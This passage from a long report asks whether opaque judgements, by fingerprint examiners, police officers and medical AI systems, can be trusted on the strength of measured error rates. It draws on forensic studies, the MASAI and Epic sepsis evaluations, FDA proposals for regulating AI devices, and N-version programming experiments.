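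### Examiners as black boxes

Police use error control on witnesses. In a blind line-up, the officer in charge does not know who the suspect is and so cannot steer the witness, even by accident. The police fill the other places with people they know to be innocent, so a witness who picks one of them has clearly made a mistake. Neither safeguard requires knowing how the witness recognises a face. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* accordingly treats the validity of eyewitness identification as depending on the methods police use to collect and interpret a witness's memory.

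The same approach reached forensic laboratories much later. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists advising the White House, reviewed methods for linking a trace from a crime scene to a person or an object. It called a method objective if its steps are defined so exactly that people need little or no judgement to carry them out. Scientists can test each step of such a method. Matching fingerprints by eye is subjective, because examiners decide for themselves which features to use and how much similarity is enough. PCAST concluded that scientists must treat a subjective method as a "black box" in the examiner's head. They test it by giving many examiners many samples whose source the scientists already know, and counting the wrong answers. Without such a count, in PCAST's view, an expert's statement that two samples match has no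 value as evidence.

This is the Validation View applied to people, and nobody followed it for most of the history of forensic science. Police had used fingerprints for more than a century, and courts had accepted examiners' opaque judgments without knowing how often they were wrong, before the first large study of examiners' accuracy appeared in 2011. A 1984 Justice Department publication had called the method infallible.

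Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*. Each pair had a latent print, the often smudged kind that people leave on objects, and a clear print taken from a known person. For the pairs from different people, the researchers chose prints that looked alike, using a search of the FBI's database of more than 58 million people. The examiners declared a false match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons, or about 0.1 per cent. They wrongly ruled out a true match in 7.5 per cent of comparisons.

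These rates depend on whether they include comparisons in which the examiner reached no conclusion. PCAST left those out, which raised the false positive rate to 0.17 per cent. Allowing for chance, it advised telling jurors that the rate could be as high as 1 in 306. The only other study that PCAST considered properly designed, by the Miami-Dade police, found 42 false matches in 995 conclusive comparisons, or 4.2 per cent. The Miami-Dade researchers suspected that 35 of the 42 were clerical errors. PCAST refused to discount them after the fact, which seems right, since a clerical error can also put an innocent person in jail.

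In the 2011 study, examiners' memories of their own mistakes and their credentials were poor substitutes for a test. About 85 per cent of examiners wrongly ruled out at least one true match during the test, yet 65 per cent of those who answered a survey said they knew of no such mistake since finishing their training. Examiners with long experience were no more accurate than others. Professionally certified examiners reached a conclusion more often, but their error rates were not significantly lower.

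No two examiners made the same false match, so an independent second examiner would probably have caught all six. Missed matches were harder to catch. Counting every matching pair that examiners saw, including those with a latent print they judged unusable, they wrongly excluded 5.3 per cent. If their mistakes had been independent, two examiners would both have excluded the same true match at a rate of

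0.053 × 0.053 ≈ 0.3 per cent.

Ulery and colleagues estimated the real rate at 0.85 per cent, because some pairs misled many people. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) describes a newer test of 156 examiners, in which false matches made up 0.2 per cent of responses to pairs from different people. One examiner made most of those false matches. An accurate average for the profession can therefore be badly wrong for the expert in a particular trial.

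Measurement also showed that bitemark analysis, which compares a mark on skin with a suspect's teeth, did not work. In two of the experiments that PCAST reviewed, certified analysts matched a mark to the wrong person about one time in six. In another, 38 analysts answered three basic questions about photographs of 100 injuries, including whether each injury was a human bite. At least 90 per cent of the analysts agreed on all three questions for only 8 injuries. Asking for reasons would not have revealed this. In an Australian study, one analyst cited experience for being certain that a mark came from teeth, while another cited experience for doubting it.

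Prosecutors and the FBI objected to PCAST's approach. The National District Attorneys Association, or NDAA (2016), accused the council of imposing its own criteria and intruding on the courts' role in deciding what evidence a jury may hear, though PCAST had left that decision to judges. The FBI (2016) complained that the council never explained how many black-box studies would be enough. This is fair, since any cut-off is partly a matter of judgement, but it doesn't give courts a reason to accept an untested method. Researchers have since run more of these studies. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, estimated false positive rates of 0.7 per cent for bullets and 0.9 per cent for cartridge cases.

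### The Madrid fingerprint

A low error rate did not protect Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon. After terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, the FBI matched a print from the evidence to him with what its examiner called "100 percent certainty". A second FBI examiner and a court-appointed expert confirmed the match. FBI agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May, and he spent 14 days in custody. After his arrest, Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, according to the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG).

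The FBI's second examiner knew what the first had concluded, so that check was not blind. The first examiner's reasoning was also faulty, because the examiner marked seven points on the latent print, then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's print after seeing it. Anyone who looked only at the finished comparison would have seen an impressive list of similarities and missed the fault, which lay in the order in which the examiner arrived at them.

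The FBI now requires examiners to finish and document their analysis of a latent print before they look at a suspect's, and to record separately anything they change afterwards. A study by FBI scientists has since found that in more than 90 per cent of identifications, examiners altered their marks on the latent print after seeing one that appeared to match. Most of those identifications were correct, so a change does not prove an error. But the one false match in the study rested almost entirely on features that the examiner had added later.

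PCAST wanted every laboratory to adopt the FBI's rules. It also distinguished between foundational validity, which a method has if tests show that it can give accurate results, and validity as applied, which it has if the examiner used it properly in a particular case. To establish validity as applied, PCAST required laboratories to open their procedures, results and notes to review by other scientists. So even the leading example of treating people as black boxes includes a partial audit of logic. The notes show which features an examiner relied on and when, although they cannot show how the examiner's brain judged two ridges to be alike.

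### Grounds for warrants and stops

Police also have to give reasons before they act. An American officer who wants a warrant must swear to the grounds for it, usually in a written affidavit, and persuade a judge that they amount to probable cause. The Smoking Gun's *FBI Admits Fingering Wrong Man* reports that the affidavit in Mayfield's case relied on the fingerprint, but also mentioned his visits to a mosque and a child custody case in which he had represented a man convicted of terrorism offences. The affidavit acknowledged that Spanish investigators had questioned the match in April. According to OODA Loop (2004), the affidavit added that US officials believed the Spanish were "satisfied" after an FBI visit to Madrid.

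The affidavit did not prevent the arrest, because the judge knew only what the agents had written. It became public only after the court had dismissed the case. Reporters could then compare each claim with what the Spanish police had said, and see how little evidence there was apart from the fingerprint. Under *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision, a defendant can have evidence excluded if the police obtained a warrant with knowingly or recklessly false statements and the remaining grounds would not have justified it. Defendants could not use this rule if officers did not have to write their grounds down.

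A police officer can briefly stop someone in the street without a warrant but must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" that justify the stop. The Supreme Court set this standard in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), which ruled out stops based on a hunch alone. The case began when a Cleveland detective, Martin McFadden, noticed two men on a street corner. He could not say exactly what had first drawn his attention to them, but he could describe what he saw next. The men took turns walking past the same shop window and looking in, about a dozen times in all, and talked to each other after each trip. The Court accepted this as a reason to investigate.

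McFadden's first impression was as opaque as a radiologist's quick judgement of a mammogram. The Court asked him for facts that would justify the stop to somebody who did not share his instincts, rather than for an explanation of the impression itself. A judge can assess such facts without knowing what went on in the officer's mind.

This also makes the rule easy to evade. An officer who stops a driver because of race can cite a broken tail light, and in *Whren v. United States* (1996) the Court held that a real traffic offence makes the stop reasonable whatever the officer's motive. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection still forbids the discrimination, but to detect it, someone would have to compare many stops and see whether the officer overlooks the same fault in other cars. And if an officer searches someone and finds nothing, there is usually no prosecution, so no judge hears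 the reasons.

### Judging a method and challenging a case

An error rate does not even fix the probability that a particular match is correct. Let s be the share of true matches that examiners recognise, f the share of non-matching pairs that they wrongly declare to match, and p the proportion of pairs that really do come from the same finger. The probability that a declared match is right is then

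sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

For the 2011 study, PCAST gives a sensitivity (s) of 92.5 per cent and a false positive rate (f) of 0.17 per cent. If half of the pairs come from the same finger, 99.8 per cent of declared matches are right. If only 1 in 100 do, the share falls to about 85 per cent. To estimate p, the prior probability that the print is a real suspect's, an investigator needs evidence from outside the laboratory. In Mayfield's case, no passport stamp or ticket linked him to Spain. A lawyer can argue in court about such evidence or its absence, whereas the method's error rate is the same for every defendant.

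The claim that human practice relies on error control without transparency is about half right for medicine. Doctors can act on judgements they cannot fully explain, and the main checks on them cover procedures and results. But those checks miss a great deal, and hospitals depend on notes and explanations when they investigate an error. If a hospital installed an opaque system and relied on its existing safeguards, its incident reports would miss about half of all harm, and its review meetings would have less to discuss.

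The description fits forensic laboratories' current scientific standards better than their history, and even those standards call for a record of how the examiner reached each result. It is mostly wrong for stops and warrants, because the law requires grounds before police act. An officer who can cite only an unexplained risk score is in much the same position as one with a hunch, unless the score's track record can count as a fact.

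Drug-sniffing dogs offer a precedent for relying on test results when courts cannot inspect how a detector works. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a dog's alert can give police probable cause for a search if the dog has performed well in controlled tests. A well-tested machine might be accepted on similar grounds. But the Court also allowed defendants to question the particular alert, for example by arguing that the handler had prompted the dog or that it was working in unfamiliar conditions. To challenge a machine in the same way, a defendant would need to see the audit trail and know whether anyone had tested the system on similar inputs.

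## How much can testing establish when nobody can see inside?

Doctors have relied on test results in this way since long before *Florida v. Harris*, prescribing drugs even when nobody understands how they work. The philosopher Alex John London uses this practice to defend opaque medical software.

### Drugs without a known mechanism

Doctors used aspirin to treat pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London argues that such cases are normal in medicine. Structural engineers understand loads and materials well enough to explain why a bridge will stand, but knowledge of disease is much patchier. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. Half of those that reach phase III, the last stage of trials before approval, fail there.

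Plausible explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. They could have given patients clear and convincing reasons for the operation, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

London concludes that accuracy matters more than explanation where knowledge of causes is poor. If an opaque system misses 10 cancers in every 1,000 patients who have one, and a model simple enough to read misses 30, a hospital that chooses the readable model misses 20 more cancers per 1,000 such patients. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of other benefits to patients, which he accepts might outweigh the loss.

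London would limit each system to the exact task on which it had passed its tests, compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which follow patients over time and measure their outcomes, and keep auditing it afterwards. By the same rule, he considers a pneumonia model that scored patients with asthma as low-risk accurate for some uses and untested for others. Few systems have met this standard. Medical Device Network reports that developers evaluate many of the AI devices on the American market mainly on stored data or fixed benchmarks. A drug company could not win approval with a calculation that its drug would have helped past patients. London's analogy with drugs therefore supports only opaque systems that have passed similar trials, which excludes much of what hospitals now use.

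### Computational reliabilism

London's argument is about what is good for patients. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma asked in 2021 when a doctor is justified in believing an opaque system's output. Their answer, computational reliabilism, comes from earlier work on computer simulations. According to the formal version in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025), a person's belief in a proposition at a given time is justified if it results from a reliable simulation. The person does not have to know how the simulation works, much as people trust their own memories without knowing how memory works.

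Supporters of the theory judge a system's reliability by its record of correct answers, but also by how well engineers designed, coded and maintained it, whether it draws on accepted scientific knowledge, and whether it serves the goals of the communities that are supposed to accept it. Durán and Jongsma add that good grounds for a belief are not enough to justify acting on it. A doctor may have good grounds to believe that a treatment offers the longest life expectancy, while the patient would rather avoid its side effects.

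Hatherley raises a difficulty for cases in which doctor and system disagree. Under the theory, it seems the doctor should defer to whichever is more reliable, but which one that is can depend on which patients are counted. Suppose a system is right for 97 per cent of 900 ordinary patients and 70 per cent of 100 patients with an unusual history, while a doctor is right for 93 and 90 per cent. The system is more accurate overall, at 94.3 per cent to the doctor's 92.7, but the doctor is more accurate for patients with the unusual history. Real patients belong to many groups at once, by age, sex, illness and hospital, and a tester who compares ever narrower groups soon has too few patients in each.

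### How many cases are enough?

A simple calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that a system makes a certain fatal error with an unknown probability p for each patient, and that a test on n independent patients finds no such error. The probability of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would have made the result less than 5 per cent likely, so the highest value left satisfies

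(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. Even if the system makes no errors in 300 cases, it might still kill 1 patient in 100. The table shows the same calculation for larger tests and for a group that makes up 1 per cent of the patients.

| Patients tested without an error | Highest error rate not ruled out, all patients | Highest error rate not ruled out, the small group |
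|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A tester would need 3 million patients, or would have to recruit deliberately from the small group, to be as sure of the results for that group as 30,000 patients allow for the whole population. Testing how often a system misses a disease is harder still, because only patients who have the disease count. If 7 per cent of hospital patients have sepsis, a tester needs about 430,000 patients to find 30,000 who have it.

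If the test turns up one error, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 cases instead of 30,000. Even a very good system, with a true error rate of 1 in 100,000, will make at least one error in about a quarter of tests on 30,000 patients.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, and patients in one hospital share scanners, staff and habits of record-keeping. If each hospital supplies m cases, and ρ measures how strongly errors cluster within a hospital (from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely), the test is worth roughly

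n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With 1,000 cases from each of 30 hospitals and a ρ of only 0.01, the 30,000 cases are worth about 2,700. A clean result then rules out error rates above about 1 in 900, not 1 in 10,000.

These limits apply to people too. Nobody tests a doctor on 30,000 cases, and the fingerprint examiners in the 2011 study compared about 100 pairs each. Software has an advantage because every copy of one version works the same way, so hospitals can pool their results, whereas pooling two surgeons' records would not show how good either of them is.

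### Choosing a denominator

A tester also has to decide what to divide the errors by. In a 2026 trial of face recognition in Western Australia, the system scanned about 905,000 faces and raised 209 alerts, 8 of them wrong. The wrong alerts were

8 / 905,000 ≈ 0.0009 per cent of faces, and

8 / 209 ≈ 3.8 per cent of alerts.

Both figures are correct. The smaller one is the chance that the system will wrongly flag a passer-by. An officer responding to an alert needs the larger one, which is the chance that the person flagged is not the person on the list. The larger figure is based on only 209 alerts, so its long-run value could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 7 per cent.

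As with fingerprint matches, the larger figure would change in a different crowd. The other 201 alerts were right, but if the system scanned as many faces in a place with a tenth as many wanted people, it would raise about 20 correct alerts and still about 8 wrong ones. About 29 per cent of its alerts would then be wrong, although the software had not changed. Neither figure measures how often the system failed to recognise wanted people, because nobody knows how many of them walked past.

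### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a breast screening trial in Sweden, came close to what London asked for. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them look for signs of cancer.

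The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This is a stricter test than checking whether the software agrees with radiologists, who may miss the same tumours. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (about 93).

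The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI-supported method "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent in interval cancers. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method narrowly passed. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) credits AI with a 12 per cent reduction in interval cancers. The researchers did observe that reduction, but the interval is also consistent with no reduction, and chance could easily have produced a gap of 11 women.

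Other results were clearer. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, a difference that chance would not easily explain. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer correctly received a clear result. Radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do with AI. The higher detection rate should be interpreted carefully, because it can also rise when screening finds slow-growing tumours that would not have caused symptoms within two years. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which is encouraging, but the researchers reported that comparison only descriptively.

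In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial gives no error rate for the AI alone and no support for removing the last human reader. It also covered only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists had moderate to high experience. The researchers did not collect data on ethnicity, and with only about 175 interval cancers among more than 100,000 women, they could hardly have compared small ethnic groups even if they had.

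Within those limits, the trial is strong evidence for the Validation View. It gives a Swedish clinic with the same equipment and similar staff good grounds for screening this way, without anyone having to explain how the network scores a mammogram.

### Epic's sepsis model in Michigan

Epic developed its first sepsis model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems, a far larger sample than most trials have. Epic reported an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

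In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an outside test of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the threshold they used, which was within the range Epic recommended, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false. The model missed the other 1,709 patients with sepsis, or 67 per cent. It flagged only 183 patients whose doctors had not given antibiotics promptly.

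Timing explained much of the gap. When the researchers also counted scores from the three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then, doctors had often started to act, so the late scores partly reflected what staff already suspected. Epic objected that the study had not allowed for the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on.

The researchers found the fault by auditing outcomes, without seeing the coefficients, which counts in favour of error control. But they published their result about three years after the model's release, when hospitals had already used the model on patients. The second version performed better in the 2026 validation, though the two studies covered different hospitals and are not strictly comparable. Some organisations were still using the first version four years after the Michigan test.

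### Drift and updates

A prediction model and the data it receives are less stable than a lithium tablet, which has the same ingredients in Michigan as in Sweden and will have them next year. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it handles in use. Hatherley describes three common causes. A hospital may replace its record software, so that the same facts arrive in a different format. Richer people may move into a poor district, bringing different illnesses. A celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, leading many more people to ask their doctors about it.

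Differences in equipment add to the problem. Keith Dreyer of Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, told MedTech Dive that the group had 2,000 scanners and that "none of them are the same". The same article quotes Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who doubted that any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

A drug's performance can also change after its trials, because bacteria become resistant to antibiotics and doctors prescribe drugs to patients who are older or sicker than those in the trials. So drugs and software differ only in degree, and the difference is smallest when developers leave a model unchanged. But resistance usually builds over years, while a change in a hospital's record system can worsen a model's performance overnight.

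Developers can respond to drift by retraining the model on newer data, but the updated model is a different system from the one that passed the test. Hatherley cites research showing that added data can lower a model's overall accuracy or make it worse for the group it already served worst. Even training on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. If two hospitals each retrain their copies on their own patients' data, a doctor who works at both may get different diagnoses for the same symptoms.

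An update that improves the average can still harm particular patients. One measure of this is the compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right).

Suppose the old version is right for 900 of 1,000 patients and the new one for 930, but both are right for only 860. Then C, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new one preserves, is 860/900, or about 0.96. The update fixes 70 errors and introduces 40, and the new errors affect patients for whom staff had learned to trust the system. Experiments that Hatherley cites found that people working with a model did markedly worse just after an update, until they had learned how the updated model behaved.

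Hatherley calls the underlying problem "update opacity", meaning that experts cannot tell why the new version gives a different output from the old one on the same input. He argues that testing the new version does not remove the problem, because what matters is how well staff and software perform together. He also considers whether this is a double standard, since doctors change their minds without telling colleagues. He answers that a colleague can ask a doctor what changed, and that one doctor affects far fewer decisions than a widely used model.

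Error control can handle some of this. A hospital that keeps the old version of a system can run it alongside the new one on the same patients and list every disagreement, without understanding how either works. It can also rerun a stored set of test cases after each update, which no drug company can do with past patients. But neither check shows which version is right for a new patient, and stored cases become a poorer guide as the hospital's patients and equipment change. The drug analogy therefore holds for a particular version used on patients like those in its trial, and developers have to re-establish it after a substantial update.

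### Simulated patients

Much of the evidence on newer systems comes from simulations. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system for diagnosis. The system and a group of generalist physicians each worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 per cent of the time and the physicians 47 per cent.

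The size of the gap depends partly on how the physicians have to work. In November, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs America's main public health insurance programmes, cited an earlier study of MAI-DxO in a policy roadmap. National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* reports that the system scored 85.5 per cent in that study and practising physicians about 20 per cent. The physicians could not consult reference books, search engines or colleagues as they normally would, which may partly explain their low score.

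Even so, the system did far better than the physicians in both comparisons, and a simulation can include rare diseases that might take years to appear in a clinical trial. But medical journals choose case reports because they are puzzling, and each one ends in a diagnosis, so scores on them cannot show how often a system would wrongly diagnose healthy people. Nor can they show whether real patients would describe their symptoms as clearly, whether doctors would follow the advice, or whether anybody would live longer. MASAI followed real women for two years to see who developed cancer. Microsoft's results cannot replace a trial like that, but they are a good reason to run one on MAI-DxO.

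### Examining machines like doctors

Regulators must now decide how much of this evidence to require. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, covers systems that generate text, images or other content in response to open-ended requests. According to MedTech Dive, no device on the American market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way. Users can ask such a device almost anything, so its developer cannot test every input. The same question may also get different answers.

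The FDA's main idea is to assess the competency of these devices, much as medical boards assess doctors. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* quotes the agency's reasoning that "clinicians are not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter". Examiners test a doctor's knowledge and reasoning on a sample of problems, and the doctor then practises under supervision.

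Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes how such a device might be tested. It would first be given benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems in areas such as clinical knowledge, safety and communication. Clinical confirmation would follow. Depending on the risk, the developer might run the device on past patients' data, have clinicians judge its answers, or carry out a prospective study. The developer could also use "shadow deployment", running the device in a working hospital without letting its outputs affect anyone's care.

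The evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A device that estimates a person's long-term risk of heart disease would need less evidence than one that tells people whether to go to an emergency department. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence each level of risk would require.

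Hill's argument about human and machine minds helps explain a weakness in the comparison with doctors. Examiners can infer something about a doctor's behaviour in untested situations from a few hundred questions because they know a great deal about people who pass. A candidate who can manage a complicated case of heart failure will almost certainly not recommend a drug that does not exist. Examiners lack this background knowledge of a new AI model, so they can infer less from its score about what they did not test. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 1,000 independent questions is compatible with an error rate of about one in 330.

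The FDA also has to choose what to compare AI devices with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two options, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". About half of clinicians would do better than a device that only matched the median, so whether a patient benefited would depend on which doctor the device replaced. A panel is a higher standard, but if most of its members made the same error, that error would count as the right answer. CMS's roadmap sets a looser test, that clinical AI should be "better than today".

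### Monitoring after release

The FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Developers might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watch for declining performance. This could catch drift, which no test before release can rule out.

Testing works less well for rare errors. Suppose a device advises 1,000 patients a day and makes a fatal error for 1 in 10,000. If reviewers check 1 per cent of its outputs, they see 10 cases a day and need 3,000 days, more than eight years, to check 30,000. In that time, the device would make about 300 fatal errors. Checking every case would take 30 days, but only if somebody found out what had happened to each patient, and hospitals often fail to record harm. If the device were updated during the review, the earlier cases would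 also come from a different version.

A manufacturer may build its device on another company's general-purpose model, which that company can update at any time. The FDA is asking manufacturers how they would detect such updates. For changes a manufacturer can foresee, the agency may rely on predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer describes modifications and gets permission for them in advance. A draft Senate bill would go further and let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*.

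RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects to claims of general "competency". It prefers testing the specific tasks a device is meant to perform, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and recording where the device is unreliable. London similarly wanted to restrict each system to the tasks at which it had succeeded in trials.

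Other responses concern who should evaluate these systems. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. MedTech Dive found that after an earlier FDA request about monitoring AI devices, patients asked for stronger reporting, while device companies opposed new requirements. Makers know their software best, but they have a commercial interest in good results. A university hospital ran the first outside test of Epic's model to attract wide attention, and found that the model performed much worse than the company had reported.

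Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will accept less evidence before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. The agency has offered this trade for other devices but, in her experience, has been reluctant to follow through. She adds that the FDA has yet to explain how developers should set pass marks for devices whose answers vary. The FDA's paper is not binding, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

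ECRI, a non-profit that studies patient safety, has an FDA contract to help develop ways of evaluating AI devices in actual use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) quotes ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, as saying "There can't be any black boxes". But he asked suppliers for a label, like the one on food, showing whose data they had used to develop and test a device. Such a label would help a hospital judge whether the tests covered patients like its own, even if nobody could follow the model's computation. Schabacker also questioned the value of having a clinician glance at each AI-read X-ray. A hospital that relies on this safeguard needs to measure how often the clinician catches a serious error.

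## Do second opinions work when the opinions come from machines?

A clinician who glances at an AI-read X-ray is giving a second opinion. Wenger's version for machines is to act only if several systems agree. This could go wrong if the systems agree on a wrong answer, or if they disagree about a patient who needs treatment.

### Two readers for one mammogram

In Britain and much of Europe, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) used 99,013 Dutch mammograms to measure what the second reader adds. Neither reader knew the other's opinion, and the programme recalled a woman for further tests if either saw something suspicious.

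The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, finding 82 more cancers and raising 530 more false alarms. Some of those 82 women may have gained little, because the invasive tumours that only the second reader caught were more often low-grade, and some such tumours never cause harm.

The Dutch programme acts when either reader is suspicious, which is the opposite of Wenger's rule. If it had acted only when both readers agreed, it would have missed those 82 cancers, more than a tenth of the total, and any that only the first reader had noticed.

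Other programmes send disagreements to arbitration. In Gateshead, in northern England, a third reader reviews every case that only one reader wants to recall (Morrell, Lowes and colleagues, 2024, *Change of arbitration strategy in an NHS BSP unit*). At a hospital in Bath, a group meets weekly instead, and it discussed 395 patients in 18 months (Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues, *Arbitration/consensus meeting, is it worth it?*). The group recalled 212, of whom 51 had cancer, and spared the other 183 further tests.

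Arbitration can also overrule a correct warning. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* examines cancers that Swiss doctors diagnosed between screening rounds. Radiologists had noticed something at the previous screening and discussed it at a conference in 26.1 per cent of these cases, but they had investigated further in only 13.5 per cent of all cases. They had therefore dismissed a warning in about one case in eight, although what they had noticed may not always have been the tumour.

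### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The engineering equivalent of a second opinion is called N-version programming. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority output. This method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do.

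Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students did not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million new inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. Given the individual failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

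Programs from both universities shared these failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

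In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI systems. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas 115 such inputs would be expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing those points, which is sometimes a different circle.

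Voting still helped. On average, single programs failed on 387 of the million inputs, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131. But one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and a vote easily overrules such an outlier. Voting did much less to prevent mistakes that programs shared. More than two-thirds of the groups never failed, while the rest failed on about 416 inputs each, close to the maximum of 419. This suggests that most of the failing groups contained two programs with the same fault.

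### Why separate work leads to shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why this happens. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them that fail on input x. If two teams work independently, the probability that both of their programs fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives E[θ²]. Since the variance of θ is E[θ²] − (E[θ])²,

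P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is what the joint failure rate would be if the programs failed independently. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so even teams that never communicate will, on average, produce programs that fail together more often than that. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

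Suppose that two diagnostic systems each err on 1 per cent of patients, and that all the errors fall within a hard 5 per cent of patients, for whom each system is wrong one time in five. Then

E[θ] = 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01

E[θ²] = 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002.

The two systems are both wrong about the same 0.2 per cent of patients, 20 times the 0.01 per cent expected if their errors were independent. If they only answer yes or no, then among 10,000 patients they disagree about 160 and agree on the wrong answer for 20. Resolving every disagreement correctly would cut the errors from the 100 that either system makes alone to 20, a large improvement. But a hospital that had assumed independence would have expected only one error to remain.

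The result changes if the two teams have to use different methods, A and B. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, give the formula for this case:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

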